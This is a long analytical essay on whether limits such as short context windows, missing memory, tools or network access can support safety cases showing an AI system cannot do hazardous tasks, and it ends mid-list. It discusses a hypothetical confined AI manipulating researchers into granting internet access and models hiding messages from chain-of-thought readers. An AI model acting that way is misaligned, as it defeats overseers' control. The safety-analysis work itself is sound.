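# Architectural and affordance limits as arguments that an AI system cannot perform a hazardous task

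## What the arguments say and how the limits work

A rule-out argument is an argument that a given AI system cannot perform a given hazardous task. The familiar kind is based on a lack of knowledge or skill. Testers give the system problems from virology or network intrusion, it fails them, and the testers conclude that it does not know how to do the task. Another kind is based on a lack of means. The system's context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, may be too short for the task (the window is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words). Or the system may keep no memory between sessions, have no tools or network connection, or be able to take only a few kinds of action. A system with all of these limits might still know everything the task requires.

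Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, give the example of a system that is able to browse the web but has no internet access. Once connected, it can browse without retraining. They call such access an affordance, meaning a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to a system. An affordance can also supply knowledge, which blurs the line between what a system knows and what it has the means to do. In another of their cases, a model has no offensive cyber skills of its own but may show them after someone puts the documentation for the relevant software into its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text).

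An architectural limit comes from how the model is built, such as its native context length or the amount of serial computation it can do per output token. The distinction between architectural and affordance limits matters because anyone who calls a model can usually give it a tool, but lengthening its native context requires changing the model.

Arguments about limiting what an AI can do are older than language models. Around 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed running an AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, but conceded that a perfect seal would make the system useless, since people must at least observe it to benefit from it. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to formalise this as the AI Confinement Problem and proposed a protocol that he thought might delay the harm. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom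 considered an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even with that restriction. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished "boxing", which minimises a system's contact with the outside world, from "stunting", which limits its abilities or its information. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13*, he thought it hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe while keeping it useful, and warned that a strong system may infer a great deal from little information. All these writers had hypothetical superintelligences in mind. A limit that would not hold a superintelligence might still hold a much weaker system, so their pessimism does not settle whether such limits can stop a given AI system from performing a hazardous task.

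### How each limit works

Training a language model fixes its weights, a large set of numbers. Each later call to the model takes in text as a sequence of tokens and produces further tokens one at a time, using only information in the weights or in that sequence.

The context window is the maximum length of the sequence. *Context windows*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the training data. The guide counts the response as part of the window, so 190,000 tokens of input in a 200,000-token window leave 10,000 for the answer and any reasoning before it. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 200,000-token window, and Claude Fable 5 has a million-token window.

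The software around the model determines what happens when the context window fills. With older Claude models, the API (the interface through which programs call the model) rejected a request that was too long. With newer ones, generation runs until the window is full and then stops. A chat interface can instead drop the oldest text and continue the conversation without it. The window therefore limits how much text the model can use at once without limiting how long the system can run. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, which is known as "context rot", so the usable window is somewhat shorter than the nominal one. This slightly strengthens a rule-out argument, but a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't establish a point at which the task becomes impossible.

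The lack of memory between sessions has a different cause. Calling a model does not ordinarily change its weights (unless the system keeps training during use), so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless software puts it there. Anthropic describes its Messages API as stateless by default, meaning the calling program sends the full conversation history with every request. A chatbot seems to remember what a user wrote a minute ago because the program has just sent those words again. Persistent memory, or information kept from one session to the next, therefore requires either a change to the weights or a store outside the model. The store can be a text file, as long as something writes to it and later feeds its contents back to the model.

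Tools work through a similar division of labour, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* lays out for programmers:

1. The program sends the model a message along with a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts.
2. The model's reply may contain a request in a set format, giving a tool's name and its arguments.
3. The program reads that request and runs the operation, which might be a database query, a file write or a web request.
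4. The program sends the result back as text, with the earlier conversation, and repeats the cycle until a reply comes back with no tool request in it.

Software that prompts a model, stores its notes, runs its tool calls and feeds back the results is called scaffolding, or a harness. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." Without this software, a perfectly formed request to delete a file is only text and deletes nothing. The absence of tools is therefore a real barrier to direct action, but the barrier depends entirely on code outside the model, and little code is needed because the standard pattern is a single loop. A person can also take the loop's place by copying commands out of a chat window and running them, so a lack of tools mostly rules out action *without a helper*.

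Operators sometimes limit how many rounds the loop may run. Anthropic does this for the tools on its own servers. When a request reaches the cap, the reply is marked as paused, and the caller can send the conversation again to continue the work. Such a cap therefore doesn't limit the length of the whole task.

Network isolation acts at step 3. The operator runs the tools on a machine that has no outside connection or blocks outgoing traffic, so a command to fetch a web page fails however well the model wrote it. But this isolates only that machine, and one system's tools may run in several places. Anthropic's customers run shell commands and file edits on their own computers, while Anthropic's servers run web search and web fetching. A customer who cut the shell off from the internet but left web fetching on would have isolated only part of the system. A claim of isolation has to cover every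 machine that runs code for the model.

The action space is the set of actions that a system's outputs can trigger. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) divides it into external actions, which affect the world, and internal actions, which retrieve from the agent's long-term memory, write to it, or reason in short-term memory. Under this division, a system without persistent memory lacks one of the internal actions, so the memory limit and the action-space limit overlap. *Agents in the Large* (2026) still describes language agents much as the 2023 paper does, as a model within a system of memory, actions and decision procedures.

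The number of tools is a poor measure of an action space. A tool that reports the weather for a named city can do one harmless thing, while a shell, which is also one tool, can run any command that the machine will execute. Anthropic publishes ready-made formats for a short list of tools that includes a shell, a browser and control of a whole desktop. A system with only five tools could therefore have almost no power to act, or nearly as much as a person at a keyboard.

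### The form the arguments share

The premises below are a reconstruction, and no single author's wording. R stands for whichever resource the argument turns on.

1. **Need:** the task needs resource R.
2. **Lack:** the system lacks R.
3. **No way round:** nothing else can stand in for R, and the system cannot obtain it.
4. **Duration:** this stays true for the deployment window, the period that the safety claim covers.

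If all four premises hold, the system cannot perform the task during that period. The premise that nothing can substitute for R is partly redundant, because if something else can stand in for R, the task needs only R *or its substitute*, and the premise that it needs R is false. It is still worth stating separately because people usually decide what a task needs by picturing one way of doing it, and they don't consider other ways unless somebody looks for them.

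The system's lack of a resource is normally the easiest part of the argument to establish, because the developer can read the context window size off a specification and the tool list off a configuration file. No such document lists every substitute for the resource or every way the system might get it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there, so its weakness at addition doesn't show that the system can't produce the sum.

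How long these limits last is a separate worry, because other people can give the system what it cannot get for itself. Sharkey and colleagues say a system's affordances depend on how widely its developer distributes it, its interfaces and scaffolding, whether it trains online, and its guardrails. Most of these can change while the weights stay the same, and thieves who copied the weights would change several at once. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances. That seems right for an argument of this form, since the proposed change would make one of its premises false.

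The published structure closest to this form is the standard one that *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out for inability arguments, which claim that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the strategies by which users or the system itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) aimed at passing them, and the developer must show that such fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the system has. The system must keep failing them throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or its developers modify it. The red team must also be about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system are.

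Both structures include the premise about duration. For Clymer and colleagues, extending the window would mean assessing the system again, as with regulatory certificates in other industries. Their evidence is that the system tried hard and failed, while the resource argument relies on an inspection of what the system has. Inspection takes much less work, and it is possible even where nobody would want to run the test, which is probably a good part of its appeal.

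It still depends on the hardest step, however, which is showing that the red team is competitive. Clymer and colleagues single this out as difficult to justify because, for example, red teams will probably not discover the best scaffolding for a given task. They suggest replying that advances in scaffolding will be too small to make the system dangerous, or that the developer can monitor the advances and reassess. Better scaffolding is one source of error among several for an argument about skill, but it is a more serious problem for an argument about memory or tools, because scaffolding supplies both.

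### A running example

A hypothetical AI system that must run unattended on rented servers for a month and pay its own costs needs network access, a way to pay, and a record of its work. As illustrative figures, that record comes to about 50 million tokens, and the system's context window holds 200,000.

The record is 250 times the length of the window, or 125,000 pages at 500 pages per window. Spread evenly over 30 days, the work would fill a new window about every three hours. A developer might reasonably think this shows that the system cannot perform the task, especially since the record would be 50 times the length of even a million-token window.

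The argument's weak point is its premise about how much text the task needs in view. A month of work produces 50 million tokens, but a single step may not need all of them. Let T be the total record, C the window, and w the largest stretch of text that any single step needs in view. The window by itself blocks the task only if w is greater than C. The ratio T/C is 250, but it gives no information about w, which can only be found by analyzing the task. If paying this week's bill takes the current balance, the invoice and a page of notes, w might be a few thousand tokens, which fits easily in the window. If some step requires comparing everything that happened over the month, w could approach T.

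When w is small, the rest of the record has to be stored outside the window until a later step needs part of it. Without an outside store, the system loses everything older than about three hours unless it keeps restating the important parts before they leave the window. A short window combined with no outside store is therefore a much stronger argument than a short window alone, but a developer who relies on both limits has to show that both will last.

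Payment is a different sort of resource because it depends on accounts and credentials, which inspecting the model would not reveal. The system clearly needs it, since the task as stated includes covering the costs. Substitutes are harder to rule out, because money from any source would do, and the developer would have to consider every source the system could draw on during the month.

Network access gives the cleanest argument of the three. Nobody can operate a rented server without communicating with it, so the task clearly requires a connection, and an engineer can check directly that the system lacks one. Because the task is unattended, having a person relay messages doesn't count as a workaround, although a developer who worries about accomplices should analyse that as a separate task. The remaining uncertainty is how long the limit will last. The system lacks a connection only while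 the operator keeps it closed, so over a month the premise is a prediction about what the operator will do.

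## Whether these are claims of inability or of control

A developer whose system has no network connection may write that the system "cannot" run rented servers for a month. This could mean that the model can't do it wherever anyone runs it, or only that the model can't do it as it runs today on the developer's own machines, with the connection closed. The developer needs different evidence for each claim, and different events would make each one false.

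Clymer and colleagues treat inability and control as separate kinds of safety argument. An inability argument is a claim that a system is too weak to be dangerous, even if its developer open-sourced it and removed all restrictions, and even if it ran on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. A control argument is a claim that the system could not cause the harm given the measures its developer has put in place. They compare the system to someone who might steal a diamond. An infant who cannot walk yet won't steal it whatever the security is like, whereas an adult robber in jail is prevented from stealing it only as long as the jail holds him.

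A system without a network connection resembles the robber in jail. The hypothetical system that has to run servers for a month might be good at renting them and paying the bills, and be stopped only by the lack of a connection. It might also lack the skill, but a developer could establish that only by testing.

A control argument requires that the developer has secured the model's weights and that the control measures actually restrict the system. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the measures. The developer must then show that neither users nor the system can evade the measures. This takes the same kind of evidence as an inability argument, except that the red team looks for ways to evade the measures, and the developer assumes that some users and some AI systems will follow their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. A configuration file that lists no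 tools is evidence for only a small part of what the developer must show.

Inability and control arguments can overlap. Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring advances in scaffolding for inability arguments, but this works only while the weights are secure, because the developer must be able to withdraw the system. A developer who relies on such monitoring therefore also relies on weight security, which is a premise of the control argument.

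Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, allow for change differently in a sample inability argument. Their hypothetical system is open to anyone with a free account. The safety case includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for further training with over 10% of the pre-training compute. The developer must prepare a new case once progress has used up the buffer. A buffer makes much more sense for a skill, which may improve gradually, than for a missing tool, where the gap closes completely as soon as somebody connects one.

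### Isolation and unlearning

Clymer and colleagues classify isolation as a control measure and divide the argument for it into two claims. The first is that the system can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels. Their example is an "air gapped" system, cut off from outside networks, that interacts with only a few trusted developers. The second is that the system cannot cause the harm through those channels.

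An engineer can inspect the channels, but what the system could do through them depends on its abilities, especially how well it can persuade or mislead the people at the other end. A developer who hoped to avoid testing the model therefore still has to test it, at least for persuasion and whatever else a text channel allows.

Isolation can be a strong safety argument even when it is classed as a control measure. Clymer and colleagues rate its maximum strength as "strong", meaning it could bring catastrophic risk below an acceptable level without help from other arguments. They doubt its scalability, which is how useful a system can become while the argument still applies to it. They rate scalability "weak" in one place and "moderate" in another, but their reasoning supports "weak". A "moderate" rating would require the argument to cover systems that automate at least half of cognitive tasks,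 weighted by economic value, in one or more of the ten largest economies. They think isolated systems cannot do that because most cognitive tasks require interacting with the world.

This doubt is about usefulness, not leaks, and is close to Bostrom's worry about stunting. If it is right, the main threat to an isolation argument may be the developer, who has a commercial reason to open another channel as soon as the model is good enough to use one.

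Another doubt Clymer and colleagues have about control measures in general is that a system capable of superhuman work might produce evasion plans that no red team has considered. They are more hopeful for moderately capable systems, because the red team has private knowledge of the countermeasures, can try again after a failure, and can use AI assistance.

Clymer and colleagues also classify unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, as a control argument. This is more surprising, because a model that has lost a fact seems to lack something internally. They consider both filtering the training data and erasing facts after training. The developer then keeps fine-tuning the system on related questions to check whether it has relearned the facts, and erases them again if it has. This repeated checking probably explains the classification, since a developer can keep erasing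 facts only from a model it still holds, and anyone else with the weights could teach the facts back. Even with these checks, Clymer and colleagues think unlearning needs support from other arguments, because many strategies, such as persuading people to help, don't depend on particular facts.

### What a missing tool takes away

Some of the confusion comes from the word "capability", which Sharkey and colleagues split into three:

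- Absolute capabilities are everything that a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it can get them.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has, together with those it could eventually obtain from where it is.

A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet access has browsing as an absolute capability but not a contextual one. A trained model in cold storage is a more extreme case. It has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but that capability is neither contextual nor reachable until somebody loads the model. In the calculator case, having a browser makes six-digit addition a reachable capability for GPT-4.

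Removing a tool always shrinks a system's contextual capabilities, meaning what it can do right now. It shrinks the system's reachable capabilities only if the system can neither recover the tool nor find a substitute, and it leaves the absolute capabilities unchanged. For example, Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can affect the world only by talking to researchers through a terminal. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate them into giving it internet access. Its reachable capabilities are then dangerous even though its contextual capabilities are small.

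These categories correspond fairly well to the two kinds of argument. A specification or a tool list describes contextual capabilities. A control argument has to cover reachable capabilities, because the system and its users have the whole deployment window to obtain more. An inability argument has to cover something close to absolute capabilities, which a missing tool doesn't affect.

The qualifier "something close to" is necessary because absolute capabilities are too broad. If any hypothetical affordance counts, a model that can open a calculator has the absolute capability to do six-digit addition, and a model that can start a program has the absolute capability to do nearly anything that some program does, so almost no inability claim would hold. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by asking only about realistic settings. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which tools are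 realistic. Web access, a shell and a text file obviously are, but it is not obvious whether a specialised laboratory robot is.

A developer also cannot assume that capabilities and affordances vary independently. Sharkey and colleagues treat them as separate dimensions, but point out that highly capable systems are more likely to be targeted for theft and more likely to be able to copy themselves to outside systems, so the two may rise together at high levels. A limit that depends on secure weights would then be least reliable for the systems where it is most needed.

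Memory is hard to classify under this scheme. Sharkey and colleagues say that new affordances leave a system's absolute capabilities constant, but they count prompts and retrieval databases (stores of text that a system searches while it works) as parameters of the system, and changing those can alter its absolute capabilities. A system reads its external memory back into its prompt, so that memory could count as either an affordance or a parameter. If the server-running system writes down last week's balance, the file looks like an affordance. If it writes down which intrusion methods worked and later follows those notes, the system has gained a skill. One file could hold both kinds of notes. Testing a system without memory therefore doesn't show the limit of what it could do with memory, even if the question is only about skill.

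*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) instead defines an agentic system's capabilities as the actions it can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has. Internet access and code execution are capabilities under this definition, and a system loses them when someone removes the tools. The definition is reasonable for an organisation that wants to apply stricter controls to systems that can do more. However, "the system lacks the capability to execute code" can then be a statement about configuration, which a reader used to Sharkey and colleagues' terms could mistake for a statement about the model.

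### Control-based and intrinsic limits

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a finer classification, drawn from a review of 112 studies. One family in it consists of claims that a system is safe because of limits on what it can do. They call four such limits control-based:

- Actuation: the system cannot issue direct commands to industrial equipment.
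- Access: it cannot connect to external databases or the internet.
- Tool use: it can run only tools from an approved list.
- Modality: it processes text only, with no images, audio or video.

They call two other limits intrinsic. A knowledge limit means the model cannot access or infer information outside its authorised or trained domain. A goal limit means the model has no persistent goals, cannot modify itself, and cannot start its own tasks beyond a defined session.

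The arguments they give for the two groups are close to those of Clymer and colleagues. For a control-based limit, the developer argues that the system could do serious harm but is restricted, that nobody will modify it to lift the restrictions, and that nobody will steal the weights. For an intrinsic limit, the developer argues that the system cannot do serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it.

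Missing tools, networks and actuators are easy to classify as control. Neither a short context window nor a lack of persistent memory has its own entry, although the definition of a goal limit mentions sessions, which comes close to covering the lack of memory.

A text-only model, with no component for taking in images or producing sound, is harder to classify. Lee and colleagues' definition of control-based limits covers architectural design choices as well as external ones, so their wording covers this limit. But calling it a restriction on the model seems odd, since someone who stole the weights would still have a text-only model. The thief could pair it with a second model that describes images in words, or with a speech synthesiser that reads its output aloud. With more effort, someone could train the model to handle images or sound itself. Sharkey and colleagues cite Flamingo, whose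 makers fine-tuned a vision model and a language model to operate as one. The text-only limit therefore supports a true claim of inability about the unmodified model on its own, but rules out few tasks.

The intrinsic side has the opposite problem, because it includes limits that can be removed by modifying the model. Lee and colleagues count refusal as intrinsic if it comes from training and as control-based if it comes from a filter or other software around the model. But a model trained to refuse a task can usually still do it. Clymer and colleagues would call this trustworthiness, meaning that the system could cause harm but behaves well, rather than inability or control.

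Lee and colleagues call knowledge limits intrinsic, but Clymer and colleagues classify unlearning as a form of control. The second classification seems safer because a user can fill some gaps in knowledge by pasting documentation into the prompt. A gap should be called intrinsic only if filling it would be difficult for everyone who might realistically get hold of the model.

Goal limits can also come from the software around a model. A model behind a stateless interface doesn't start tasks by itself, but a short program that calls it every hour would start them with no human present.

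Lee and colleagues say that their categories are meant to overlap and should not be used as a decision tree. That is fair for a descriptive taxonomy, but a developer still has to know whether a particular claim depends on secure weights, and the labels alone are not enough to determine this.

### What it is to be able to do something

Philosophers have noted a similar ambiguity in saying that a person "can" do something. A locksmith who has left her tools at home can open a locked door in one sense but not in another. In the terms used by Kadri Vihvelin and others, she has the *narrow* ability, which means having what it takes, but lacks the *wide* ability, which also requires the means and the opportunity. Her lack of tools isn't evidence about her skill, and a burglar who wanted her help could supply the tools.

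In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply this literature to machine learning. Roughly, they hold that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. Trying, in their sense, doesn't require the model to have intentions. A model counts as trying to add two numbers if aiming at addition is the best explanation of its output. A tester can check this by changing one of the numbers, which should change the answer, and by rewording the question, which shouldn't.

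The fuller definition requires *some* set of background conditions under which the model reliably succeeds whenever it tries. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that its weights and architecture compute, so prompts, filters and scaffolding all belong to the background. If a model fails without a tool but would reliably succeed with one, its failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability. They compare such a model to an expert on Ming vases who makes mistakes in a badly lit room but still has his expertise, which he could use if someone turned on a light.

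They apply this to a hypothetical content filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model and filter together lack the harmful ability, but the model itself still has it, and the filter masks it. They suggest that the model has the generic ability but lacks a "deployment-specific" one. This distinction gives an honest way to word many rule-out arguments. "This system, as deployed, cannot send email" may be true and easy to support even though "this model cannot send email" is false.

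For Harding and Sharadin, by contrast, the context window is a limit on what a model is able to do. Most language models have a maximum input length fixed in training. They treat this limit as a feature of the function itself, so no prompt or scaffolding can enlarge it. The model cannot take in more than that at once, although a task such as running the servers may never require it.

Harding and Sharadin accept that especially complex scaffolding may count as a change of architecture and so create a new model. A developer could then say, correctly by this definition, that a different model from its own ran the servers. Any harm would be the same under either description, so a safety claim should cover the model and scaffolding together, whether or not they count as a new model.

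Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what a user can do with it, and observe that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that cannot create malware itself. A rule-out argument about the system alone leaves that possibility open. This matters especially when the argument relies on the system lacking tools, because a person can supply both physical labor and a network connection.

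They suggest that a text-only model can perform an action if some string of text would implement it, and that the action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce such a string. The equipment that receives the text determines which strings implement an action, so a text-only model's action space depends mostly on its surroundings.

### The four limits under one test

Asking whether a claim would still hold if someone else ran the weights with tools of their choice separates claims of inability from claims of control more reliably than the labels do. This test applies the open-source condition from Clymer and colleagues' definition of inability to one limit at a time. Action space has two rows in the table because software enforces some limits on actions, while the model's output format imposes others.

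| Limit | Where it lies | Would the claim survive? | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short context window | In the model | Only for a task with a step that needs more text in view than the window holds, and only until someone alters the model | Inability for such a task, otherwise control |
| No memory between sessions | Usually in the surrounding software | No. A text file will do, with a program that writes to it and feeds it back | Control |
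| No tools or network | In the surrounding software and machines | No. The new operator connects them | Control |
| Few permitted actions | In the surrounding software | No. The new operator permits more | Control |
| Text-only output | In the model | Rarely. The format stays the same, but other programs turn text into actions | Inability only where no available equipment can turn text into the action |

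The context window is the limit that best qualifies as an inability, but only if the developer has worked out how much text any single step needs. Otherwise the argument also relies on the system having no external storage, which is a control rather than an inability.

A lack of memory is clearly not an inability, despite memory's odd position in Sharkey and colleagues' scheme. A stranger with the weights can give the system a notebook, whether that counts as an affordance or a new parameter of the system. The stranger could also keep training the model during use so that it stored information in its weights, though that takes more work than saving a file.

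A company that keeps its weights on its own servers may object that the test is too severe, because no stranger is going to run the model and a safety claim should be about the world as it is. The objection is reasonable, but it relies on the weights being secure. It therefore concedes that the argument is one of control, and the company needs evidence about its security to support it. A company that publishes its weights cannot make this objection. Under the test, its claims about memory, tools and permitted actions give no assurance about what others will do with the model.

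Securing a model's weights isn't always enough to keep it from having tools. A customer who reaches the model through a programming interface normally writes the program that runs the tools, and so can choose them. If a developer sells this kind of access, the claim that "the model has no tools" can become false within a day, even if the weights stay secure. The control argument therefore also assumes that the developer decides what software may call the model and what that software does with the replies. This assumption is plausible for a chat product with a fixed interface, provided that users don't carry out the model's instructions by hand, but very implausible for a general-purpose interface.

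### Limits that are part of the design

Some researchers think a developer can build limits into a system so deeply that they are more than restrictions. The best-known recent proposal is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no agency and would be designed to explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit uncertainty in both. They present it as safe by design and as an alternative to building ever more capable agents.

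This goes well beyond removing a browser from a tool list, since the hope is that the system has no aims of its own that a browser would serve. If that worked, a control argument would have one fewer adversary to consider. The system would have no reason to manipulate the researchers at its terminal into giving it internet access, and the gap between its contextual and reachable capabilities would shrink, because it would not be looking for ways to gain capabilities it lacks.

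An argument that a system is safe because it lacks goal-directed tendencies is a *trustworthiness* argument, not an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues list "non-agency" among the properties that could support a trustworthiness argument. Such an argument requires secure weights too, along with reliable testing of the system's behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances and a case that the behaviour will persist throughout deployment. Testers could miss goal-directed behaviour that appears only on rare inputs or after conditions have changed.

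The more serious objection is that somebody else can supply the agency. A program could ask the system which action would most probably bring about some result, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. This loop could pursue a goal even if the question-answering part had none of its own. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that early software such as AutoGPT gave language models the ability to behave like autonomous agents, but thought the models were too unreliable to make full use of it. A Scientist AI that gave accurate answers about the consequences of actions would presumably suffer less from that problem, so the same accuracy that made it useful as an adviser would make it useful inside the loop.

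A person can supply the agency that the system lacks, as with the older idea of an Oracle AI that only answers questions. That lack of agency offers little protection against someone who has a harmful plan and wants good advice. If Clymer and colleagues are right that most cognitive tasks require interaction with the world, developers would also face commercial pressure to give the system tools.

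Designed-in limits fail the strict test but still have some value, because some would take far more effort to remove than others. Connecting a shell to a model takes a short program. Giving a text-only model native vision takes training, and restoring a whole field of knowledge left out of the training data might take a lot of it. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the amount of compute used in the fine-tuning that elicits it. The same measure would suit these limits. If removing one required resources that only a few organisations have, a developer could reasonably claim inability with respect to everyone else, provided that it had estimated the resources needed and named the actors excluded from the claim.

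## What formal results prove about bounded models

A claim that an AI system cannot perform a task is most likely to be true when it rests on an architectural limit, and researchers can prove theorems about such limits. The theorems concern transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Some show that a transformer cannot solve certain problems in a single pass, and others show that it can solve those same problems if it can write down intermediate steps or use external memory.

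### A single pass

A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions of the text in parallel, but only later layers can use its results. The number of sequential steps therefore barely grows as the input gets longer.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a limit on what transformers can compute in one pass by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The proof's main assumption is that, for an input of n tokens, every number inside the transformer has on the order of log n bits, which is enough to record a position in the text but not to pack the whole text into one number. Under this assumption, every problem that a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to uniform TC⁰. This is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial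 size, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to an output, and "uniform" means that one simple procedure can generate the circuit for any input length.

Many useful problems probably lie outside TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal also list a standard form of AI planning among the problems out of reach. The limit does not depend entirely on their precision assumption, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same limit at levels of precision far beyond anything practical. A recent review, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that essentially all known results for transformers that do not write out intermediate steps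 place them inside TC⁰.

A developer still can't use the theorem to rule out a particular hazardous task. It is asymptotic, so it applies only to large enough inputs, with no stated threshold, and Merrill and Sabharwal accept that a transformer might solve small cases easily. It also concerns exact solutions, while an attacker may need only one that is good enough. Most importantly, it doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as language models ordinarily do when generating text.

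### Written steps

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so results from the top layer return to the bottom layer and the computation can continue.

How much chain of thought helps a transformer depends on the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, in which a finite table of rules controls a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

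| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| On the order of log n | Only problems that need very little memory (on the order of log n) |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and possibly some harder ones |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results, but not the upper limits, assume an idealised form of attention (the operation by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens) and slight changes to the standard design. Both kinds of result allow numerical precision to grow slowly with the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that transformers can compute anything that polynomial-size circuits can if they write out polynomially many steps.

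There is also no point at which more steps stop helping. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that raising the number of steps from r to r^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, lets transformers solve strictly more problems, provided that r is a reasonable function of the input length n and is at least n. Earlier results imply that transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ steps than with t. The proof uses padding, which lengthens the input with dummy symbols, to show that if a smaller increase added nothing, going from t to t⁹ steps would add nothing either, which contradicts those results.

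A cap on how much a model may write therefore limits what it can compute, at least for long inputs. But a caller may be able to get past this cap, as with the cap on rounds of tool use, by sending the unfinished text back to the model.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

If a long serial computation has to pass through written text, people who read the text may see part of it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a measure of how much of the computation readers could miss. They treat the model's whole run, including the tokens it feeds back to itself, as one circuit of elementary operations such as additions and multiplications, and mark the points that people can interpret, normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path with no marked point between its ends, in the shallowest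 circuit of reasonable size that does the same job.

Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, so the calculated figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text raises the bound by only 20 steps. A longer context window therefore lets a model use more text, but hardly increases how much serial reasoning it can do between one token and the next.

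Changes to the architecture matter far more. Some experimental designs feed the model's internal activations back into it in place of words, which multiplies the depth by the number of times this happens if nobody can interpret the activations. Persistent memory that stores readable text leaves the depth unchanged, but if it stores unreadable activations, the model's size and text length no longer bound the depth, because each session can build on hidden work from earlier sessions.

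The measure depends on a judgement about what people can interpret. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Under their rule, outputs count as interpretable only if the model first learned to produce them from human-understandable material, and only if nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed the model to read them as another type of data. A developer can apply this rule before training begins, but the resulting measure ignores ordinary later training, even if that training makes the text illegible in practice. Across models with published weights, they found that the depth has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two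 of GPT-4's.

Models that don't write from left to right need separate analysis. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a model that revises a whole block of text over several rounds. It concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, but that future models that reason in their activations may not.

An argument from low opaque depth shows at most that a system cannot perform a hazardous task without writing down some of its reasoning. This helps only if somebody reads the text and can stop the system, so it supports a control argument rather than a claim of inability. The developer would also need to know how much serial reasoning the task takes, which is hard to establish, and several thousand elementary operations between tokens may be enough. The text could also be legible but misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers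 can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking writing, and expect that training a model to do this would eventually work.

### A fixed window with an outside store

The results on written steps apply to a transformer that can look back at everything it has written, which a fixed context window does not allow. If the model is deterministic, its next token depends only on what is in the window, and the window can hold only finitely many different texts. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that such a model is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. No finite automaton can check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long expression.

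A model with a fixed context window is a finite automaton, but this is a weak limit because the number of possible states is so large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window can hold about 10^1,000,000 different texts. A laptop with fixed memory is also a finite automaton, which is not a reason to consider it safe.

Schuurmans then showed how an outside store removes even this limit. In his construction the model plays the part of the Turing machine's rule table, and the store plays the part of its tape. The store is a dictionary that holds the symbol at each tape position, the position of the head, and the current instruction. One cycle runs as follows:

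1. A small program fetches the current instruction, a prompt that describes one state of the machine.
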